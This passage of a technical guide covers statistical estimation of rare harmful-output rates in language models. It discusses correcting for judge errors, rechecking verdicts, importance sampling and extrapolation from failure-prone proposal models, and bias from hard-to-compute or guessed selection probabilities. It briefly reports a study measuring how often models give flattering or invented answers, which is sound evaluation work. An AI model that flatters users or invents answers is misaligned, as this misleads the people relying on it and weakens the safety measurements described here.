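When harms are rare, uncertainty about r has almost no effect because of the factor p², but uncertainty about f counts in full. Suppose the developer tests the reviewers on 50 outputs known to be harmful and 2,000 known to be harmless. Under the best split, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.13 percentage points, which is more than the true rate. The uncorrected estimate has a standard error of 0.093 percentage points and a bias of 0.090, so its root mean squared error is also 0.13. The correction therefore removes the bias without bringing a single estimate closer to the truth on average. Estimating f with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take about 100,000 known harmless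 outputs, because rare mistakes, like rare harms, take a large sample to measure precisely.

An early survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, had this problem. According to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, the survey's revised unweighted estimate was that 1.2% of residents had antibodies. The test's false-positive rate was about 0.5%, but could plausibly have been from 0.2% to 1.2%. One reanalysis estimated that between 0% and 2.1% of residents had antibodies.

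The corrected rate can also be negative, if the estimate of f is higher than the measured rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated a judge's specificity (one minus f) on a set of film recommendations from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that set were negative. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) replaces negative values with zero. That is sensible for a single report, but a developer who averages several estimates should keep the negative ones, because replacing them would raise the average.

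Bayer and colleagues also construct intervals for weighted samples that allow for uncertainty in all three quantities. One version of their method finds the upper limit on the measured rate by allowing for an extra positive result with the largest weight in the sample. For a clean sample under the best split and perfect reviewers, a one-sided 95% limit of this kind is 0.23%, the same as the joint ceiling in the last section. In their simulations, the intervals kept their stated coverage, while the coverage of competing methods was often well below the stated level.

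### Error rates for the right outputs

The correction requires the average f over the harmless outputs in the pool. Reviewers may make more mistakes on some outputs than on others, so a convenient test set can give the wrong average. Suppose f is 3% in the high band, where much of the material is borderline, 0.3% in the middle band and 0.03% in the low band. The average over the pool is 0.082%. But the best split oversamples the high band, so the unweighted average among reviewed outputs is 0.43%. With perfect sensitivity, the measured rate is 0.18%, and correcting it with 0.43% gives a harmful-output rate of about −0.25%.

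Dobi and colleagues avoid this by estimating r and f on a random part of the same daily sample, using the same weights. This gives the error rates that apply to their metric, averaged over Pinterest views. They publish the uncorrected rate and switch to the corrected one when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the labelling bias approaches the smallest change they want to detect.

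Reusing reviewer error rates measured on another model is also risky. Suppose a new model version halves the true rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, but its outputs are more ambiguous, so the reviewers' false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. With perfect sensitivity, the measured rate for the new version is 0.25%. Correcting it with the old f of 0.1% gives 0.15%, so the developer would conclude that the harmful-output rate had risen by half. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal when comparing two language models' accuracy on exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's r − f was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Correcting both models with the same error rates produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The correction divides by r − f, so a small r − f magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.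 Fiedler recommends reporting r − f for each model before trusting a comparison.

No correction helps if the judge detects nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a case in which an automated judge of customer-transaction agents flagged no failures. The measured rate was zero, and reweighting couldn't recover the true rate.

### Reviewing the harmful verdicts twice

A developer can also have more reliable reviewers check some of the verdicts and subtract the errors they find. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) analyse this method in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* for the case where the checked outputs are a random subsample. It is the difference estimator with the original verdicts as predictions, and it is unbiased if the more reliable reviewers' verdicts are correct. They prove that in large samples it has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

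When harms are rare, rechecking every harmful verdict is far better than rechecking a random subsample of all verdicts. If the developer rechecks a random tenth of the reviewed outputs in the example pool, each false positive has a one-in-ten chance of being included, and each one found counts ten times in the correction. The standard error would be about 0.26 percentage points. Only about 16 verdicts are harmful, and rechecking them all to remove the false positives would bring the standard error back to 0.043 points.

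Rechecking only the harmful verdicts leaves missed harms uncorrected, so at a sensitivity of 90% the estimate would be 0.01 percentage points too low on average, which is small compared with the standard error. The developer could also recheck a random sample of the harmless verdicts, but if it rechecked 100 of them, the weight of any missed harm it found would be multiplied by about 20. A missed harm in the low band would then represent about 15,000 prompts.

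The second reviewers also need to be independent of the first. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which could have biased the human labels towards that verdict. Pinterest's specialists find that false positives are usually borderline cases, on which a second reviewer may well make the same mistake. Pinterest sends the most influential positives to specialists when an alert fires. A developer who rechecks positives only when an estimate is surprisingly high would remove false positives from the high estimates but not from the others, which would skew comparisons between periods.

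### Putting bounds on a judge's errors

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate together with the error rates of a language-model judge. The method uses a small set of outputs labelled by both humans and the judge, and a much larger set labelled only by the judge. It finds the values of p, r and f that make all these labels most likely, keeping r and f within set bounds. By default, the bounds are 75% credible intervals calculated from the human-labelled set, so they narrow as that set grows.

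The bounds reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% in tests on a toxic-comment classifier and on unsafe text from a language model. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence, and allows different error rates in each group, reduced it by up to about 23% on the comments and by more than 30% on the unsafe text. The largest gains came when human labels were scarce.

If the bounds exclude the true error rates, the estimate has a bias that more data cannot remove. Shen and colleagues show that, for small errors in fixed values of r and f, the bias from an error in r is p/(1 − p) times the bias from an equal error in f. At a harmful-output rate p of 0.1%, an error in f therefore biases the estimate 999 times as much as an equal error in r. Their theory does not cover intervals calculated from the same labels as the estimate.

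The developer's own labels would give only loose bounds in the example pool. If 2,000 randomly chosen outputs included two false positives, the 75% interval for f would run from about 0.06% to 0.25%, which is wider than the rate being estimated. The interval for r would depend on about two harmful outputs. Bounds from an earlier model could be much tighter, but they would be safe only if the judge made the same mistakes on the new model's outputs.

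### Wrong labels that look like rare failures

Wrong labels can also cancel the benefit of choosing which items to label. This happened in the film-review failure that Berrada and colleagues reported, where a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model guided the test of a model of the same size. The researchers inspected the items on which the tested model had the highest loss and found wrong labels on 75% of the 45 items with a loss above 5 and 67% of the 136 items with a loss above 3. Removing the 45 items from the pool of 10,000 reduced the problem, and removing all 136 restored the gain from guided selection.

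This probably happened because the guide and the tested model both answered these items correctly, so the guide predicted low losses and gave the items small selection probabilities. When one of these items entered the sample, its wrong label produced a high loss, which the estimator multiplied by a large weight. A smaller guide with 7 billion parameters worked well in the same test.

Removing high-loss items isn't suitable for harmful outputs. About 45 of the 136 removed items had correct labels, so the tested model had failed on them, and the filtered pool has a lower true loss than the original. A harmful output that the classifier rated as safe would look much like these items. The developer should have such an output reviewed again and keep it in the pool whatever the verdict.

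### When the same prompt gives different outputs

The pool rate p describes one saved output per prompt. A developer may instead want the regeneration rate, the average of each prompt's chance qᵢ of producing a harmful new output. The developer selects prompts as before, generates g fresh outputs for each, and has them reviewed. If hᵢ is the harmful share among the outputs to prompt i, the estimate is

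(1/N) Σ hᵢ/πᵢ,

summed over the selected prompts.

For any selected prompt, the expected value of hᵢ is qᵢ. The proof for the Horvitz–Thompson estimator then applies with qᵢ in place of yᵢ, so the estimate is unbiased for the regeneration rate. This is true even with one fresh output per prompt, provided the developer reviews that output and doesn't replace it because it looks uninteresting.

Under Poisson sampling, the variance is

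(1/N²) × [Σ qᵢ²(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ + Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/(gπᵢ)].

The sum containing qᵢ² comes from the choice of prompts, and the sum containing qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) comes from the randomness of the outputs. Drawing more outputs per prompt reduces only the second sum. With one output per prompt, the best selection probabilities are nearly proportional to √qᵢ, as in the square-root rule. As the number of outputs per prompt, g, grows, they become nearly proportional to qᵢ itself, because the estimate of each prompt's risk becomes almost exact.

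If reviewing is the only cost, repeats are never better than new prompts. Under uniform sampling with a fixed number of reviews, the variance is proportional to gB + W, where B is the variance of qᵢ between prompts and W is the average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ). It increases with g unless every prompt has the same qᵢ. Repeats can be worthwhile if each new prompt has a cost of its own, for example because the expert must first read a long conversation. If that cost is c_p and judging one output costs c_r, the best number of outputs per prompt is about

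g = √[(c_p/c_r) × (W/B)].

Suppose all the harm in a pool comes from 10,000 of its million prompts, and each of them has a 10% chance of producing a harmful output. W, the variance between outputs from the same prompt, is then about nine times B, the variance between prompts in their chance of producing harm. If reading a prompt costs as much as judging an output, it is best to review three outputs per prompt, which gives 20% less variance than reviewing one for the same money. If reading the prompt costs nothing, reviewing three outputs per prompt instead of one increases the variance by 20% for the same number of reviews. If the harm instead came from 1,000 prompts that always produced harmful outputs, W would be zero, and reviewing more outputs from the same prompt would not reduce the variance.

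### Very small chances of harm for a single prompt

Repeated sampling is very inefficient if qᵢ is one in 10,000. As described earlier, Angell and colleagues instead reweight outputs from a more harmful *proposal model*, a method known as *importance sampling*. For g outputs x, the estimate is

q̂ᵢ = (1/g) Σ h(x) × P(x)/Q(x),

where h(x) is 1 if the judge calls the output harmful and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the output's probability under the original model and Q(x) its probability under the proposal. This is the Hansen–Hurwitz idea applied to outputs instead of prompts. The estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every harmful output that the original model can. Its variance would be zero if the proposal produced only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the original model.

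The main test used 313 harmful requests and five open models. For each request, Angell and colleagues compared an estimate from 1,000 proposal outputs with a direct count from 10,000 outputs of the original model, and the two generally agreed. They also estimated how often two of the models gave flattering or invented answers, using 20 leading questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour.

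The direct counts are a weak check on the smallest estimates. A direct count of ten harmful outputs in 10,000 gives a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the comparison leaves out requests with a direct count of zero. One published estimate is five in a trillion, which is too small for any feasible direct count to confirm.

Small changes in wording also had a large effect. Angell and colleagues generated 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and some changed the chance of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the chance rose from 1.4 in ten million to 1.4 in 1,000. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to similar prompts, and a developer still needs to sample many of them. Angell and colleagues used estimates for 30% of the paraphrases to predict how likely the riskiest request in an unseen set of a given size was to exceed a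 chosen level of risk. The predictions matched the other 70% well, but they did not cover the average risk across requests.

A developer could replace the shares hᵢ with these unbiased estimates, which would reduce the variance from the outputs but not from the choice of prompts. At 500 outputs per prompt, 2,000 expert reviews would cover only four prompts. The method therefore needs an automatic judge, and importance sampling doesn't remove the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the original model's harmless outputs to a prompt, a true chance of 0.01% will be estimated as about 0.11%.

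*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without a proposal model. It draws only from the original model but periodically shifts its sampling budget towards partial outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare event. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety-related tasks.

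### Extrapolating from a model that fails more often

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses a series of proposal models indexed by a number α. Failures become more common as α rises. The method first uses unlabelled outputs to choose an α at which failures should be frequent but not yet close to their maximum. It then labels 1,024 outputs from that model. In the running example, 124 were failures.

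ALE assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate is linear in α between the proposal and the target model. The share of failures in the batch gives one point on the line. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so the slope of its logarithm equals the average rate at which a failing output's log-probability changes with α. ALE estimates this slope from the failures in the same batch, so it doesn't need a second labelled batch. It then extends the line down to the target. It also calculates an importance-sampling estimate from the same outputs as a cross-check.

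Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on code written by versions of the open model Qwen3-8B. They had direct counts of at least five failures for each of 41 targets, where a target is one model version on one task. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of them, including some with failure rates of a few in 100,000. The median error was a factor of 1.36 on the 29 targets with short expressions and 1.39 on the 12 with whole functions. In a related test, labelling 1,024 outputs directly from each target model found no failures for 30 of 49 targets. Another importance-sampling method, which used labels to choose its proposal distribution, had a smaller median error of a factor of 1.19 on the short expressions but needed about four times as many labels.

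The results for whole functions include several large errors. The table gives each estimate as a multiple of the direct rate. *Coverage* is the share of the target's known failures whose code also appeared among the proposal model's failures.

| Task and model version | Direct rate (failures) | ALE | Importance sampling, same outputs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 329, later version | 0.012% (21) | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
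| Task 502, training step 8 | 0.010% (5) | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| Task 502, training step 9 | 0.008% (8) | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| Task 329, earlier version | 0.39% (20) | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| Task 400, later version | 0.019% (29) | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |

When the proposal model rarely makes the target's kind of mistake, importance sampling usually gives an estimate that is far too low. Occasionally one such mistake appears with a very large weight, and the estimate is far too high. Extrapolation does better because it doesn't depend on the same failures appearing, but it can be wrong if the trend isn't linear. A developer can't calculate how well the proposal model covers the target's failures without first collecting failures from the target, which the method is meant to avoid.

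A more extreme proposal makes these errors harder to detect. In another test, importance sampling had a median error of 1.33 when the proposal was moved three steps further from the target, but one estimate was too low by a factor of 283. At two steps, a single output had supplied 99% of that estimate, and it did not appear in the batch at three steps.

ALE gives no extrapolated estimate if more than half of the labelled outputs are failures, if fewer than two are failures, or if the slope isn't positive. The estimates that were five times too high and eight times too low passed these checks. Extrapolation errors don't necessarily average out over many prompts, so using ALE's estimates in the weighted formula would no longer guarantee an unbiased rate.

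Some of the direct counts also contained errors. For Task 502, which asks for a function that converts a data file safely, all 13 failures at steps 8 and 9 came from programs that used the safe loading method but did not catch one type of error. The benchmark's security test rejected them, although they had not shown the unsafe behaviour it was designed to detect. For those two targets, an estimate that matched the direct count exactly would still mostly have measured the test's false-positive rate.

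## Selection probabilities that exist but are hard to compute

Unlike the plans so far, some sampling plans state exactly how to pick prompts but give no simple formula for each prompt's inclusion probability. The Horvitz–Thompson proof still applies if the developer can find the true probabilities, but dividing by a convenient substitute can bias the estimate even if every review is correct.

### Two draws from three prompts

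For example, a pool might contain three prompts with draw probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The developer draws one, removes it, rescales the other two probabilities to add up to 1, and draws again.

Prompt 1 is drawn first with probability 0.5. It can also be drawn second, either after prompt 2 (0.3 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.214) or after prompt 3 (0.2 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.125). Its inclusion probability is therefore 0.839. Multiplying its initial draw probability by the number of draws would give 1.0, which is too high.

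| Prompt | Draw probability | Nominal inclusion probability | True inclusion probability | True divided by nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.839 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.675 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.486 | 1.21 |

The last column shows how many times a harmful output is counted, on average, if the developer divides by the nominal value. If only one prompt has a harmful output, the true rate is 33.3%, but the estimate averages 40.5% when it is prompt 3 and 28.0% when it is prompt 1. Removing a likely prompt after it is drawn raises the chance of drawing the unlikely ones, so the true inclusion probabilities are always more even than the nominal ones.

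*A Note on R Function base::sample()* quotes a warning by the statistician Yves Tillé that the standard sampling function in R, a statistical programming language, uses this method for unequal probabilities without replacement. If a developer passes it the intended inclusion probabilities, the sample won't have them. *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities* counts more than 50 published algorithms for this kind of sampling. The R Project's *Enhancing sample.int for unequal probability sampling* proposes letting users choose a different one, and suggests conditional Poisson sampling as the reference.

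The error is small when the sample is a small part of the pool. For 2,000 draws from the example pool, with draw probabilities that follow the best split, using the nominal values makes the estimate about 0.4% lower than the true rate, far less than the standard error of 43%. The error can be larger for small test sets. Suppose a developer draws 100 of 198 questions, and half the questions are three times as likely to come up on each draw as the other half. A failure in the less likely half would then count about 1.27 times as much as it should.

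### Probabilities that depend on unseen labels

For three prompts, the developer can list every order of selection. This is impractical for 2,000 draws from a million prompts, but the draw probabilities still contain all the information needed to compute the selection probabilities, unless the developer retrains the classifier during review.

Suppose prompts 2 and 3 use the same jailbreak. If the first review finds that one of them produced a harmful output, the retrained classifier gives the other a 0.9 chance of being selected on the second draw. Otherwise, the remaining prompts keep their original relative chances. Prompt 3 now has an inclusion probability of 0.486 if the output to prompt 2 is harmless, and 0.67 if it is harmful.

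If the sample consists of prompts 1 and 3, nobody has reviewed the output to prompt 2. Without that label, the developer can't tell whether a harmful output to prompt 3 should count 2.06 times or 1.49 times, and more computing power doesn't help.

### Multiplying the chances of being missed

A tempting shortcut uses only the probabilities that were in force during the actual review. If draws are with replacement and dₜ(i) is prompt i's probability on draw t, the chance that every draw misses it appears to be the product of the separate chances, which gives

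πᵢ = 1 − (1 − d₁(i)) × (1 − d₂(i)) × … × (1 − dₙ(i)).

This formula is exact if the developer fixes all the probabilities before the first draw, even if they change between draws. It fails if the probabilities depend on what earlier draws found, because the product then uses the probabilities from only one of the ways the review could have gone.

The four-prompt pool, with the same two draws and retraining as before, shows the size of the problem. The first draw is uniform. On the second draw, the prompt just reviewed has a probability of 0.7 if its output was harmful (prompts 1 and 4) and 0.1 if not, and the other three prompts split the remaining probability equally. The table tracks prompt 1.

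| First draw | Chance | Chance that the sample then includes prompt 1 | Probability from the shortcut | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.775 | 0.323 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.077 |
| Prompt 2 or 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.316 |

The contributions should add up to 1 but add up to only 0.715. Prompt 4 has the same shortfall, so the estimate averages 0.358 when the true rate is 0.5. The true inclusion probability of prompt 1 is 0.425. The shortcut gives a much higher value exactly when the first draw selects prompt 1, because selecting it raises its chance on the next draw.

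The bias can also go the other way. In the three-prompt example, a prompt can't be selected twice, so the shortcut gives prompt 3 a probability of only 0.2 when it is selected first. As a result, a harmful output to prompt 3 would count 1.58 times on average.

### A stopping rule for document review

Li and Kanoulas (2020), in *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews*, use this shortcut to decide when people searching for relevant documents can stop. They apply it to medical literature reviews and legal disclosure, where reviewers want to find, say, 90% of the relevant documents but don't know how many exist.

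In each round, their system retrains a ranking model on the labels so far and ranks the whole collection, including documents already reviewed. It then draws documents with replacement, with probabilities proportional to log(N/rank), and reviewers label the new ones. The system estimates the number of relevant documents and stops when the number found reaches the target share of that estimate plus one standard error.

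Li and Kanoulas prove that the Hansen–Hurwitz and Horvitz–Thompson estimators are unbiased, but their proofs assume that each round's distribution is independent of earlier rounds. In their system, it depends on earlier labels. The martingale argument still shows that Hansen–Hurwitz is unbiased for a fixed number of draws, apart from a small gap. The last-ranked document in a round can't be drawn in that round because its log(N/rank) is zero. No similar argument works for Horvitz–Thompson with the shortcut. Li and Kanoulas nevertheless chose Horvitz–Thompson for their main tests because it did slightly better on their training topics.

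They tested the system on 30 medical topics, with an average of about 6,300 abstracts each, of which 1.8% were relevant.

| Target share of relevant documents | Share found | Share of collection reviewed | Topics that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.9% | 62.5% | 97% |
| 90% | 88.4% | 42.1% | 50% |
| 80% | 78.7% | 33.5% | 37% |

The system underestimated the number of relevant documents when the target was 80% or 90%. Li and Kanoulas attribute this mainly to relevant documents being rare. They also observe that the calculated inclusion probabilities approach 1 as review goes on, so each newly found document adds little to the estimate. The shortcut probably contributes, since relevant documents tend to rank highly in later rounds once reviewers have labelled them, as prompt 1 did after its first draw. Li and Kanoulas acknowledge that the stopping rule contributes too, because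 a review is more likely to stop when the estimate happens to be low. Their results don't separate the effects of these causes.

Most estimates were accurate when the target was 100%, but that is weak evidence for the estimator. Reviewers had found 99.9% of the relevant documents by then, so counting them would have been just as accurate.

Relevant documents were rarest in a collection of 685,592 emails from the energy company Enron, where about 0.15% were relevant to the two test topics. The target was to find 80% of the relevant emails, but reviewers found 68% after reading 79% of the collection. Calculating the probabilities for single documents and for pairs took about 20 gigabytes of memory for 15,000 documents, so Li and Kanoulas had to split the emails into groups of 1,000 and train a separate model on each. They blame these separate models for much of the extra reading. If memory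 grows with the number of pairs, a pool of a million prompts would need nearly 90 terabytes.

### Using the probability of each step

The developer can avoid inclusion probabilities by drawing with replacement and using the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which is unbiased, though some draws can repeat earlier ones. In the example pool, about five of 2,000 draws would be repeats if the draw probabilities followed the best split. With 100 uniform draws from 198 questions, about 21 would be repeats.

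For draws without replacement, the developer can use an estimator that Des Raj proposed in 1956. After each draw, the developer adds the harm already found to the new outcome divided by its draw probability, then divides the sum by N. The estimator is the plain average of these step estimates, which LURE combines with unequal weights. Like LURE, it stays unbiased if the classifier changes during review. The step estimates are also uncorrelated, so their spread gives an unbiased estimate of the estimator's variance.

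Des Raj's estimate depends on the order in which the prompts were drawn, although the order adds no information about how much harm the pool contains. In 1957, Murthy removed this dependence by averaging Des Raj's estimate over every order that could have produced the same sample, weighted by how likely each order was. Suppose only prompt 3 of the three has a harmful output, and the sample contains prompts 1 and 3. Des Raj's estimate is 0.42 if prompt 3 was drawn second and 1.0 if it was drawn first. Those orders have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.125, so Murthy's estimate is 0.64 for either order.

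The following table compares the estimators over all possible samples of two draws from this pool, which has a true rate of 0.333.

| Estimator | Average estimate | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Horvitz–Thompson, nominal probabilities | 0.405 | 0.423 |
| Horvitz–Thompson, true probabilities | 0.333 | 0.343 |
| Murthy | 0.333 | 0.346 |
| Des Raj | 0.333 | 0.391 |
| Hansen–Hurwitz, with replacement | 0.333 | 0.471 |

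Murthy's estimator is nearly as precise as one that uses the true inclusion probabilities. It works even in the jailbreak example, where nobody could compute the Horvitz–Thompson weight. It considers only the orders in which the sampled prompts could have been drawn, and the developer has the labels for all of those prompts. But ten prompts have 3.6 million possible orders, and if the classifier learns during review, the developer would have to retrain it for each order. For 2,000 reviews, Des Raj's estimator or LURE is the practical choice.

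### Saving one extra key

Pinterest's sampler draws without replacement by keeping the m items with the smallest random keys, −log(U)/w, where w is an item's sampling weight. If it draws two of three prompts with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their selection probabilities are 0.839, 0.675 and 0.486, the same as before.

The chance that a key falls below a fixed cutoff τ is 1 − exp(−wτ). Dobi and colleagues use this as an approximate inclusion probability, with the m-th smallest key as τ. It is only approximate because the m-th smallest key belongs to an item in the sample, so that item's cutoff depends on its own key. When inclusion probabilities are small, each harmful output counts about 1 + 1/m times. With 2,000 reviews the error is 0.05%, but in the three-prompt example a harmful output to prompt 3 would count 2.2 times.

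The developer can remove this bias by saving the next key, the (m + 1)-th smallest, as a cutoff τ without reviewing its prompt. For any prompt in the sample, this cutoff depends only on the other prompts' keys. Given those keys, the prompt enters the sample exactly when its own key is below τ, which happens with probability 1 − exp(−wτ). Dividing each sampled prompt's contribution by this probability makes the estimate unbiased, provided the developer set the weights before drawing the keys. Because the cutoff varies between samples, the root mean squared error in the three-prompt example is 0.50, slightly worse than drawing with replacement. With thousands of reviews, the cutoff hardly varies and the extra error is negligible.

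Dobi and colleagues also give a simpler approximation for small samples, w divided by the sum of all the weights. This is the probability of selection in one draw, so it is too small by a factor of m. The error cancels in Pinterest's ratio estimator, but a developer who used the approximation in the Horvitz–Thompson formula with 2,000 reviews would report a rate 2,000 times too high.

### Choosing the inclusion probabilities first

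The developer can achieve the nominal probabilities of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 with a sample of two by always reviewing prompt 1, then choosing prompt 2 with probability 0.6 or prompt 3 with probability 0.4. For larger pools, several methods start from the intended inclusion probabilities and find a procedure that produces them.

The selection probabilities in conditional Poisson sampling are hard to compute. Skalnes and Oberst find the underlying probabilities with a procedure that may need several passes, each taking a number of steps proportional to the pool size times the sample size. For 2,000 reviews from the example pool, each pass takes about two billion steps. Once the calculation has converged, no bias remains beyond numerical error. Hájek showed in 1964, as Skalnes and Oberst note, that the bias from skipping the adjustment disappears in large samples.

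Randomized systematic sampling takes less computation, and Thompson and Wu (2008), in *Simulation-based randomized systematic PPS sampling under substitution of units*, describe it as the simplest method of its kind. The developer puts the prompts in random order and lays out a segment for each, end to end on a line, with length equal to the prompt's intended inclusion probability. The developer then picks a random starting point between 0 and 1 and selects each prompt whose segment contains that point or a point any whole-number distance beyond it. This takes one pass through the pool and gives exactly the intended probabilities. The variance formula also needs the probability that each pair of prompts is selected together, which is harder to compute. An approximation from 1962 overstated the variance by 3% to 6% in Thompson and Wu's simulations with 20 units.

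### Rerunning the sampler

If the procedure is too complicated for any of these methods, the developer can run it many times on a computer and count how often it selects each prompt. Fattorini (2006), in *Applying the Horvitz-Thompson criterion in complex designs*, proposed this for environmental surveys. Only the first sample goes to the reviewers. If M further runs select prompt i Xᵢ times, the estimated inclusion probability is

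(1 + Xᵢ)/(M + 1).

The added 1 prevents division by zero. Fattorini reports in *Performing Horvitz-Thompson estimation in spatial sampling* that simulations suggest a million runs usually make the loss of accuracy negligible. Fattorini later described an algorithm that keeps adding runs until the estimated probabilities are precise enough.

Some bias remains for very unlikely prompts. On average over the possible results of the runs, the estimated weight makes a harmful output count 1 − (1 − πᵢ)^(M+1) times instead of once. With a million runs, this is practically 1 for a low-band prompt with an inclusion probability of one in 765, but only 0.63 for a prompt with a probability of one in a million. Each weight also has random error, about 3% for the low-band prompt.

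Thompson and Wu guarantee that, with 100 unsampled units, 100 million runs are enough for a 98% chance that simulation changes the final estimate by no more than 1%. The number of runs in their formula is proportional to the number of unsampled units, so the example pool would need about a trillion. They regard the guarantee as conservative, and a developer can usually use far fewer runs by pooling the counts of prompts that the sampler treats identically. Under the best split, every run selects more than 1,000 low-band prompts, so a thousand runs would determine their shared selection probability to within a fraction of a percent.

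If every prompt has its own probability, the developer can use a method from search-engine research instead. In *Efficient Search Engine Measurements*, Bar-Yossef and Gurevich estimated the size of a search engine's index by sending it random queries. A page that matches many queries is more likely to appear, so they had to know how many queries would return each page. Guesses based on the page's text were often wrong, so they tried queries that should return the page, one by one, until one did. The number of attempts is an unbiased estimate of one divided by the chance of success on each attempt. On a test index of 2.4 million documents, their size estimate had a bias of 0.01%, compared with 75% for an earlier method that relied on the guesses.

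In the example pool, for each harmful output that reviewers found, the developer would rerun the sampler with fresh random numbers until it selected its prompt again. The number of runs replaces the weight 1/πᵢ. Harmless outputs need no runs. A harmful prompt enters the sample with probability πᵢ and then takes 1/πᵢ runs on average, so the expected number of runs equals the number of harmful outputs in the pool, 1,000. Under a design close to Poisson sampling, using a single count per output roughly doubles the variance compared with using the exact weights. Averaging ten counts per output takes about 10,000 runs and increases the variance by only about a tenth.

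### When a rerun needs labels that nobody has

Fattorini's method requires inclusion probabilities that don't depend on the outcomes. If the classifier learns during review, a rerun soon selects a prompt that no expert has judged, and the simulation can't continue without that judgment. The developer could substitute the classifier's prediction, but wrong predictions would produce wrong weights. In the jailbreak example, if the classifier predicted that the output to prompt 2 was harmless when it was harmful, a harmful output to prompt 3 would count 1.38 times on average instead of once.

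Thompson and Wu had a milder form of this problem in a survey of smokers in China. Some of the selected city districts refused, and the survey team drew substitutes. Thompson and Wu simulated the whole procedure for a city with 20 districts, three of which refused. When the three were large, one of the remaining large districts had an inclusion probability of 0.807, whereas a calculation that ignored the substitution gave 0.889. For the smallest district, the figures were 0.321 and 0.284. But to run the simulation, they had to assume that no district outside the original sample would have refused, which they could not observe. A developer who replaces outputs that reviewers feel unable to judge would have to make a similar assumption.

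Reruns still work if the procedure adapts only to information available for the whole pool, such as an automatic judge's verdict on every output. When experts supply the labels, reruns also work within a single batch, because the developer already knows the earlier verdicts and current scores, and the classifier won't change until the batch is finished. Rerunning only that batch therefore needs no unseen labels, however complicated its quotas or rules for removing duplicates. The resulting probabilities are conditional on everything before the batch. For each batch, the developer can therefore add the harm already found to the weighted harm in the batch, as Des Raj's estimator does for a single draw, and then average the results over batches with weights chosen in advance.

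## Selection that was not recorded, and prompts with no chance of review

In the last section, the sampling procedure gave every prompt a definite chance of selection, even where that chance was hard to compute. Many developers also have reviews that did not come from such a procedure. Experts open outputs that look worrying, users report bad answers, red-teamers (testers who try to provoke harmful outputs) write up their successes, and moderators read everything above a score cut-off.

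With a cut-off, the developer knows every prompt's inclusion probability, but that probability is zero for prompts below the cut-off. When experts choose freely, every prompt may have some chance of review, but the chance is unknown. User reports and red-team findings often have both problems, and they usually include only harmful outputs. Datta and Polson mention non-response as another source of unknown probabilities, so even a planned sample has this problem if reviewers skip some of its outputs.

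### Dividing by a guessed probability

Suppose prompt i had a chance πᵢ of review, and the developer guesses π̂ᵢ. If the guesses are fixed, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate averages

(1/N) Σ yᵢπᵢ/π̂ᵢ.

As with any wrong probability, each harmful output counts πᵢ/π̂ᵢ times instead of once.

Suppose the developer's records show 228 reviews from the high band of the example pool, 595 from the middle and 1,176 from the low, the same numbers as in the best split. But the experts chose which outputs to review, and among outputs with the same score they were twice as likely to pick a harmful one as a harmless one. The developer doesn't know this and assumes every prompt in a band had the same chance of review.

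| Score band | Harmful outputs | Times each one counts | Estimated harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 1.90 | 952 |
| Middle | 360 | 1.99 | 717 |
| Low | 140 | 2.00 | 280 |
| Whole pool | 1,000 | | 1,949 |

The estimated rate is 0.195%, almost twice the true rate. No check on the scores can reveal the error, because the weights add up to a million and the weighted reviews have exactly the same share in each score band as the pool. The reviews would be practically the same if the pool had 1,949 harmful outputs and the experts had ignored harm when choosing what to review.

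Wu and Resnick assume that outputs with a given score are harmful equally often in the labelled sample and in the full dataset, and they sample at random within score ranges to make this true. The assumption fails in the example here, where 9.5% of the reviewed high-band outputs are harmful, compared with 5% of all outputs in the band.

### How a slight preference spoils a large sample

More reviews of the same kind do not fix this. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a plain average. If reviewers see a share f of the pool, then

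p̂ − p = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

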